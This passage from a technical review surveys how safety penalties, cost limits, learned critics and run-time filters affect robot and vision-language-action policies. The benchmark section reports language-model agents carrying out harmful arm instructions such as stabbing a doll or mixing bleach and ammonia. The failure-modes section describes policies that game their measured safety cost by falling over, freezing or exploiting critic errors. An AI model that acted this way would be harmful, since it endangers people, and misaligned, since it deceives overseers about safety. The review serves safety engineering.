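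On the laser task, the best network reached 85.7% accuracy without the safety term and 78.7% with the mildest version of the term, averaged over five training runs. In the 2021 robot tests, acceptable driving had seemed to need at least 80%. Making the network sixteen times larger recovered only a couple of percentage points.

The gesture results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. A strong form of adversarial training did not reduce the largest network's accuracy on new images, which was 88.9%, compared with 85.9% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on attacked images rose from 21% to 90%. The paper still reports a loss because it compares the 88.9% with the 94.1% that a much smaller network reached after ordinary training. An engineer choosing a network for a robot should make that comparison, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training because the networks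 also differ.

Most of these losses grew as the requirement became stricter. The same can happen with cost limits. Spoor and colleagues found that, in some tasks, reward drops steeply once the allowed cost is low enough.

### Penalties that helped

In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm to insert a peg into a hole with 1 millimetre of clearance. The arm uses position and force readings, without a camera. Its reward includes 200 for finishing the task and −10 for a safety violation, such as pressing harder than a set force, which also ends the attempt. The researchers trained eight versions of the controller, each three times with this reward and three times without the −10 penalty.

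One of the better controllers reached a reward of 100 after 12,000 steps with the penalty and 20,000 without it, and others showed a similar pattern. The comparison is slightly biased against the penalty, because only the penalised controllers lose points for violations.

Collisions during training fell for all eight controllers, by 1% to 53%. The paper lists reductions of up to 115% because it divides the difference by the smaller count. The arm with the fewest collisions had 121 per training session with the penalty and 206 without. A real arm later learned two even tighter insertions with the penalty, but the researchers did not train it without the penalty for comparison.

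In *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the benefit of the added penalties appeared only outside the simulator. The researchers trained a humanoid robot with 29 joints to copy human movements, reach poses and follow simple goals. They added six penalties, including ones for joints near their limits, abrupt changes of action, slipping feet and body parts that touch each other. The policy uses joint and motion sensors, not images.

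In simulation, removing the penalties hardly changed the scores and sometimes improved them. On the real robot, it made the policy highly unstable. Li and colleagues attribute the instability to large motor commands, which the simulator models poorly, and to foot placement that was less precise than in simulation. They describe the instability but don't measure it, so we don't know how often the robot fell.

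The simulator's scores were misleading because the penalties discourage movements that the simulator models incorrectly. Even with the penalties, the average tracking error over six movements was 1.14 on the real robot and 0.80 in simulation. An engineer who chose terms by simulated task score alone would have dropped the penalties that made the robot usable.

### Safety rewards for drivers that learned by imitation

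In driving, several groups have added reinforcement learning with safety rewards to imitation learning. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their reward penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. It doesn't reward progress, because the imitation term is supposed to teach that. The planner receives the positions of other road users, not camera images.

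A failure is a 10-second run in which the car collides or leaves the road. Route progress is the distance the car covers as a share of the distance the human driver covered. Each policy in the table was trained three times on the most difficult tenth of the recordings.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Route progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
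| Imitation while driving in a simulator | 4.21% | **2.45%** | 96.6% |
| Safety reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and safety reward | **2.59%** | 2.81% | 87.6% |

The combination had 38% fewer failures than the better of the two imitation methods on the hardest scenes, but slightly more over all scenes. It also covered about a tenth less distance than the imitation policies, so it had fewer chances to crash. Over all scenes, it had 23% fewer failures per run than plain imitation, but only about 14% fewer per unit of distance.

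Some of the combined policy's remaining failures may come from the simulator. The other cars replay their recordings and can't react, so they may run into a car that drives more slowly than the human did. Such collisions accounted for 15 of 40 sampled failures of the combined policy and 6 of 40 for simulator-based imitation.

Much of the lost progress seems recoverable. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car drove considerably further with little effect on safety, but a large reward made performance worse. They also found that a graded penalty led to fewer failures than a fixed penalty of −1 for each violation.

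Later papers report gains on a larger scale. *RAD* (2025) trains a camera-based driving policy in photorealistic copies of real streets, with rewards for safety and an imitation term that keeps the driving human-like. The policy collided a third as often as imitation-based methods and did better on most of the other driving measures. Its successor, *RAD-2* (2026), collided in 23.4% of its dangerous test scenarios, compared with 53.3% for a competing planner. It was at fault for a collision in 9.2% of the scenarios, compared with 26.4% for the competitor. Both results compare whole systems, so they show that safety rewards are compatible with good driving, but not how much the rewards contributed.

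*IGDrivSim* (2024) is closer to a controlled test. It studies policies that can see less than the human drivers they copy. Adding a reinforcement learning term with a weight of 0.05, against 1 for imitation, improved the policies' results on safety measures.

### Accidents that end the task

One possible reason for the gains is that unsafe actions also make the robot fail. This explanation fits the peg insertion task well, because too much force ends the attempt and every avoided collision leaves the arm more time to finish.

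It could also apply to SafeVLA. In a breakdown of FLaRe's cost, 96% came from hitting things in corners or just out of view, and a robot stuck in a corner uses up its 600 steps. FLaRe's runs with higher costs were also more likely to fail. The correlation between cost and success was −0.39 for FLaRe and −0.18 for SafeVLA. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety and success have become largely independent in SafeVLA, but its correlation would be significant at the usual 5% threshold and misses only their stricter 1% threshold.

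Failure can also cause accidents. A robot that can't find its object keeps driving, and the longer it drives, the more it hits. On nearly impossible tasks, FLaRe's average cost was 71.7, about six times its usual value for finding an object, while SafeVLA's was 2.2.

On the fetching task, SafeVLA had 81% lower safety cost than FLaRe, but its failure rate was only slightly lower, at 36.3% compared with 39.5%. This suggests that accidents caused few of FLaRe's failures, unless the safety term also caused new ones.

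### Room to improve

The ordinary network in the 2021 study passed all seven scenarios, and most ordinary driving networks in the follow-up had perfect records in familiar weather. An added term could at best match these perfect results.

In driving, Lu and colleagues' combined policy also had a lower failure rate than plain imitation, by 3.2 points on the hardest scenes and 0.8 points over all scenes.

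But room to improve does not guarantee improvement. FLaRe failed most often at fetching, yet the fixed penalty lowered success there by 15 points. SafeVLA's gains also did not rise steadily with FLaRe's failure rate. They were 1.6 points where FLaRe failed 9% of the time, 4.3 points where it failed 18%, and 3.2 points where it failed 40%.

### Tasks that need risk

The added terms seem to hurt performance most when they penalise behaviour that the task requires. A car has to approach other vehicles to get anywhere, and Lu and colleagues' car, which had no reward for progress, covered less distance. The following robot has to drive forward past boxes and walls, and it failed to do so. A household robot, by contrast, doesn't need to hit walls to find a bed, which may be why SafeVLA could remove most of the safety cost without reducing task success.

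A penalty can be defined so that it does not conflict with the task. Inserting a peg requires contact, so penalising every touch would have discouraged the insertion itself. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues therefore penalised only contact above a certain force.

These studies differ in robots, tasks and training methods, so the pattern is only suggestive. An engineer can check it for a particular robot before adding a term, by sorting the test runs of the policy trained on the task alone. Here are invented results for 100 runs:

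| Outcome | Without a violation | With a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 60 | 22 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 |

Suppose a safety term prevented every violation and left the other runs unchanged. Success would rise from 82 to 92 if the violations caused the 10 failures and the 22 successes didn't depend on them. It would fall to 60 if all 22 successes depended on a risky shortcut and the 10 failures had other causes. Recordings of those 32 runs should give a fair idea of which is more likely. If only safe completions count, the robot starts at 60 and can't do worse under this assumption.

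After training, the engineer can run the new policy from the same 100 starting positions. If some of the 60 clean successes have become failures, the added term is probably restricting the robot even where there was no danger.

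## How added terms fail and how the failure shows

### A robot that stops moving

The cup-fetching robot stays parked once the weight on a broken vase exceeds about 37, because standing still incurs no penalty. Real policies get stuck the same way, as Jaeger and colleagues' car did when trained on a summed reward.

A frozen robot has an excellent safety log, so the engineer has to read the log alongside a measure of activity, such as distance covered. Averages can mislead, because a robot that parks in a third of its runs and works normally in the rest looks only slightly slow. A better sign is the share of episodes with no safety cost and almost no reward, which revealed the idle cars in Tetteh and Fleming's driving tests.

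The remedy depends on when the robot stopped. If it never started moving, the penalties were probably too strong at the start, and a schedule may help. If it worked well and then stopped, the penalty's weight or multiplier has probably risen too far. A multiplier that oscillates can make a robot stop and then start again. A small reward for progress got Lu and colleagues' cars moving, but such a reward can also hide a real problem. At a weight of 50, the cup-fetching robot would start delivering again if it cut its risk to the vase from 2% to below 1.5%. An engineer who really values a vase at 50 cups should make the robot more careful before rewarding it for moving.

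### Harm outside the measured cost

A penalty term covers only the events that someone thought to count, and training reduces it in whatever way is easiest. Kumar and colleagues' four-legged robot, for example, could learn to avoid its penalties by falling over, which ends the episode. Logged episodes would then get shorter as the total penalty shrank. The remedy is a one-off penalty for falling that is larger than the total the robot would avoid. If flailing incurs a penalty of 0.4 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, flailing forever incurs a discounted total of 40, so the penalty for falling should be more than 40.

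Harms that nobody has listed are harder to catch, and the best check is to watch recordings. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *LEASH* for RoboRisk, their benchmark of dangerous household situations. A program checked each simulated run for listed events, such as a held object touching a person, but a human reviewer decided every run's final label because the researchers could not define every hazard in advance. Few teams can watch every training run, but a random sample can still reveal unlisted harms. If such a harm occurs in 5% of runs, 60 randomly chosen recordings have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

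Once an engineer finds a harm that the safety penalty omits, they can add it to the penalty. It also helps to track at least one measure of harm that isn't used in training. If the penalty falls during training while that measure stays flat or rises, the policy is probably satisfying the formula without becoming safer.

### Errors in a learned critic

Training a policy to improve a critic's forecast also steers it towards the critic's mistakes. Suppose a robot can choose among 100 movements, all of which would end 1 centimetre inside the vase's clearance. The critic's forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Most forecasts are correctly negative, but the most favourable of 100 errors averages 2.5 centimetres. The policy learns the movement with the best forecast, which appears to have 1.5 centimetres to spare.

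When *ShieldVLA* raised the gate's threshold slightly, the simulated car's cost dropped sharply, which fits this pattern. The evidence is indirect, because a higher threshold would also keep the car further from obstacles if the critic were accurate.

The engineer can detect the problem directly by running new episodes with the current policy and comparing the cost the critic predicts with the cost measured in the simulator, using the same discounting for both. The typical sign of the problem is that the predicted cost keeps falling while the measured cost stays flat.

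One remedy is to train two critics and use the more pessimistic of their forecasts, as *ShieldVLA* does for the robot arm. In the example, this lowers the best-looking forecast from +1.5 to about +0.4 centimetres, if the two critics' errors are unrelated. Critics that learn from the same data tend to share some errors, so the real benefit is probably smaller. A critic also needs a steady supply of new episodes, because the policy keeps moving into states the critic has rarely seen.

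### One penalty that drowns out another

Knox and colleagues review a 2017 CARLA reward in which the largest penalty for leaving the lane is 100,000 times the largest penalty for collision damage. If a car has to either hit a stopped van or cross the lane marking, the progress it would lose after a crash is the only part of this reward that favors swerving.

A single cost limit can have a similar effect. In SafeVLA, two of the five kinds of hazard made up 96% of the baseline policy's cost, and the limit was 20% of that cost. A new policy could meet the limit by eliminating those two kinds, even if the other three, which include touching a lit stove, became five times as frequent. This may not have happened in SafeVLA, but the limit would not have prevented it.

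The total loss can fall even if a rare hazard occurs as often as before, so the log has to list each hazard's event count and each term's contribution. If a rare hazard's count stays level while the total drops, that hazard is getting too little weight. Putting the terms on a common scale may correct this, and a rare but serious hazard can have its own limit.

### Safety that fades when the scene changes

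A safety term shapes the network only through the situations in its training data, and the robot usually runs without the term after training. If the vase looks different in evening light, the learned caution may not carry over. *ShieldVLA* reports that changing both colours and lighting raised the wheeled robot's cost by about 55%, both with the gate and with SafeVLA. The gated policy still had the lower cost, but it was no less sensitive to the change.

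New training can also make a robot more dangerous. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested eight VLAs in simulated household scenes with hazards, such as a cat in the path of a closing microwave door. The VLAs caused little harm at first, but only because they could rarely do the tasks. They caused more harm after being fine-tuned on the tasks.

A useful comparison changes one condition at a time, such as the lighting, and tracks success and violations separately. If violations rise while success stays steady, the safe behaviour is more fragile than the skill. The engineer can then vary lighting and objects during training, but the varied scenes also need hazards, since SafeVLA's multiplier achieved much less in homes without them. The safety tests also need to be repeated after every round of fine-tuning.

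### Why terms on motion do not make a robot refuse

A harmful instruction can call for a smooth movement that hits nothing. In one RoboRisk task, a person asks the robot to put a phone in a bowl of water. The path is the same as for an empty bowl, so a collision cost is zero in both cases. An intent term makes the harm more likely, because it rewards the robot for doing what the person asked. Demonstrations rarely include refusals, and a policy that ignores its instructions can't refuse the harmful ones.

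RoboHarm, which the evaluation group Robocurve published on 18 September 2026, tested five dangerous instructions on real two-armed robots. They included stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reports 22 explicit safety refusals in 300 trials:

| System | Type | Refusals in 100 trials | Harmful tasks completed |
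|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Language-model agent | 2 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Language-model agent | 20 | 34 |
| MolmoAct2 | End-to-end policy (VLA) | 0 | 6 |

Of the three models, only MolmoAct2 is an end-to-end policy. Astra and Fable are general-purpose models that control the arms through software tools. MolmoAct2 cannot refuse in words, and it completed few tasks largely because it is clumsy. All of Fable's refusals concerned the doll. According to 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra attempted 97% of its trials and Fable 80%, which means many of the trials without harm were failed attempts.

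The organisers' larger follow-up study of language-model agents, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), found that seven models refused 73% of the harmful requests in text but only 19% when they controlled a simulated gripper. On the real robot, six models refused 18% of 612 trials with gripper control. Three of them also ran with direct control of the joints and refused 41% of 252 trials. The simulated agents still refused only 18% of requests when given a list of the objects, so missing information doesn't explain the drop. In the 174 real burner runs where the models complied, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although they cite these dangers in text. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in Claude models. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100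 simulations designed to provoke failures.

RoboRisk covers more situations, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. Some instructions are harmful. Others are harmless but need a detour, or become dangerous when a hand or a pet appears. Zhu and colleagues tested six general-purpose models as planners rather than as end-to-end policies. Without added safeguards, the models caused actual or likely harm in 9% to 77% of runs.

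The researchers also tested two hosted services that return robot movements directly and so come closer to end-to-end policies. On 39 adapted simulation runs each, PokeBot's RoboAPI caused harm in 59.0% and never succeeded safely. The Dream API, which serves a model that predicts future images and actions together, caused no harm but succeeded safely in only 28.2%. This looks much like freezing, since a robot that never moved would cause no harm on the full simulated benchmark and still score a safe success rate of 31.5%, because inaction counts as success on the 29 tasks that call for a refusal. But the Dream API did move in some runs, and carried drinks around a laptop instead of over it.

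Tests on more end-to-end policies found similar results. The VLAs in *Look Before You Jump In* almost never refused. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) gave harmful instructions to thirteen robot policies, and ten model families produced an unsafe action every time. That test counts any movement above a small threshold as unsafe, even a harmless movement away from a person.

RoboHarm and RoboRisk test how finished systems respond to instructions. Neither compares policies trained with and without a safety term, so neither is evidence that such terms fail to reduce collisions. Teaching a policy to refuse would require different training data, with harmful instructions for which the correct action is to stop. Each would need to be paired with a nearly identical harmless instruction, such as one involving the same phone and an empty bowl. Otherwise the policy would most easily learn to stop whenever a phone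 is on the table.

### The case for a filter at run time

A trained term lowers the average cost over many episodes, but it doesn't rule out any particular movement. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) makes this point about training-time methods in general, and *VLSA* uses it to argue for a filter that checks every action.

The filter in *VLSA*, called AEGIS, first asks a vision-language model to name the object most likely to get in the way. It locates that object with depth cameras and encloses it in an ellipsoid, with another around the gripper. If $h$ is the distance between the two, the filter solves:

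$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u}\; \|u - u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -10\,h$$

Of the actions that don't close the gap too fast, this picks the one closest to the policy's output $u_{\text{VLA}}$. At 10 centimetres, the gripper may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 2 centimetres the maximum is 0.2 metres per second, and at zero the gripper can't come any closer.

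*VLSA* tested AEGIS on the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ in 1,600 simulated episodes with added obstacles. These are the results when the gripper could both move and rotate:

| Tasks | Collision-free episodes | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0 → 68.0% | 59.3 → 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0 → 76.5% | 60.0 → 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0 → 71.3% | 57.5 → 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5 → 59.8% | 54.3 → 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1 → 68.9% | 57.8 → 67.5% |

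A run with a collision can still count as a success here, so the scoring doesn't explain the higher averages. *VLSA* attributes them partly to the filter, which keeps the robot from knocking over obstacles that would then block its target. The comparison does not include a policy trained with a safety cost, so it doesn't show that filtering works better than such training.

The proven guarantee covers only the gripper and assumes that the cameras and models have found the whole obstacle. Collisions still occurred in 31% of the episodes, mostly because AEGIS picked the wrong obstacle or misjudged its position or shape. The rest of the arm has no protection and sometimes hit things. The filter also guards against only one obstacle at a time, so in the kitchen example it would protect either the vase or the plates.

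Another approach corrects the movement while the network is still generating it. Policies such as $\pi_{0.5}$ use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk of actions over several steps. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) checks the unfinished chunk at every step and applies the smallest correction that keeps the gripper clear of known obstacles. Suppose the sixth position in a chunk is 3 centimetres from the vase and the rule requires 5. The guidance shifts that position by 2 centimetres, and the network can smooth the path on either side of it in the remaining steps, which it can't do when a filter corrects the finished movement.

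*ConFlow* (2026) trains the network on the constraints first and makes the guidance optional. Its correction adds a term to the learned direction of refinement $v_\theta$:

$$v_\theta(x_t, t) + \lambda\,\nabla_{x_t} C(x_t)$$

$C$ is based on the smallest distance to an obstacle or another robot. This version uses the weight $\lambda$ again, so it strongly pushes the robot away from obstacles but does not impose a strict limit.

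None of these geometric filters would keep the phone out of the water. Zhu and colleagues' safeguard, LEASH, uses a fast model to score each proposed action from the camera images and blocks actions that score low. The planner also receives written safety rules. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate fell from 11.2% to zero over 276 runs, and its safe success rate rose from 79.0% to 80.8%. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker planner, still caused harm in 12.7% of runs, down from 61.2%.

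On the real arm, four of the five planners tested caused no harm with LEASH, but with only 13 runs each, their true harm rate could still be as high as about 20%. All four completed 11 of the 13 tasks safely. The other two tasks involved a blade near a person's hand, and the robots tended to decline the task or stop before finishing it.

LEASH relies on a planner that can propose something else after a rejection. An end-to-end policy that sees the same images after a rejection would probably propose much the same movement again, and the robot would be stuck. The researchers also could not attach LEASH to the two hosted services because they could not modify the services' software.

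### The reply from fail-safe imitation learning

Supporters of fail-safe imitation learning, which trains a policy with its filter already in place, argue that a filter added afterwards pushes the robot into states the policy never learned to handle. *VLSA* reports this problem in its own tests. Its filter, AEGIS, sometimes lifted the gripper over an obstacle to a height that was rare in the training data, and the policy then behaved erratically and never reached its goal. This may be why success fell on the long tasks, although success on the same tasks rose from 35.8% to 43.8% when the gripper could move but not rotate.

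The damage can grow faster than the length of the task. Let $p$ be the chance per step that the filter pushes the robot into an unfamiliar state, and $T$ the number of steps in the task. If the policy never recovers, it spends up to about $pT^2/2$ steps in unfamiliar states, so doubling the length of the task can nearly quadruple that number. If training with the filter has taught the policy to recover within $k$ steps, it spends at most about $pkT$ steps there, which grows only in proportion to $T$. With $p = 0.001$, $T = 300$ and $k = 10$, the limits are about 45 steps without recovery and 3 with it.

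A policy trained with a filter does not necessarily depend on it. In the navigation tests by Wang, Yuan and Ren, training with an override roughly halved the cost even with the override off during the test.

### What to log

| Quantity | Warning sign | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered, and share of episodes with no cost and almost no reward | The share rises as the cost falls | Freezing |
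| Multiplier, plotted with the cost | Both swing, or the multiplier stays high after the cost has dropped | Freezing, alternating with risky behaviour |
| Episode length and the reason each episode ended | More early endings as penalties shrink | Gaming the measured cost |
| A safety measure kept out of training, plus a random sample of recordings | No improvement while the training cost falls | Unmeasured harm |
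| Critic's forecast and measured cost on new episodes | The forecast is lower and the gap widens | Exploiting the critic |
| Contribution and event count of each penalty | One term dominates while another hazard's count stays level | Crowding out |
| Success and violations with only the lighting or objects changed | Violations rise while success holds | Fading safety |
| Refusals, attempts and completions for harmful orders and their harmless partners | Few refusals and many failed attempts, or refusals of harmless orders | No real refusal |
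| Share of actions the filter changes, and success after a change | Success is much lower in runs where the filter stepped in | Unfamiliar states caused by the filter |
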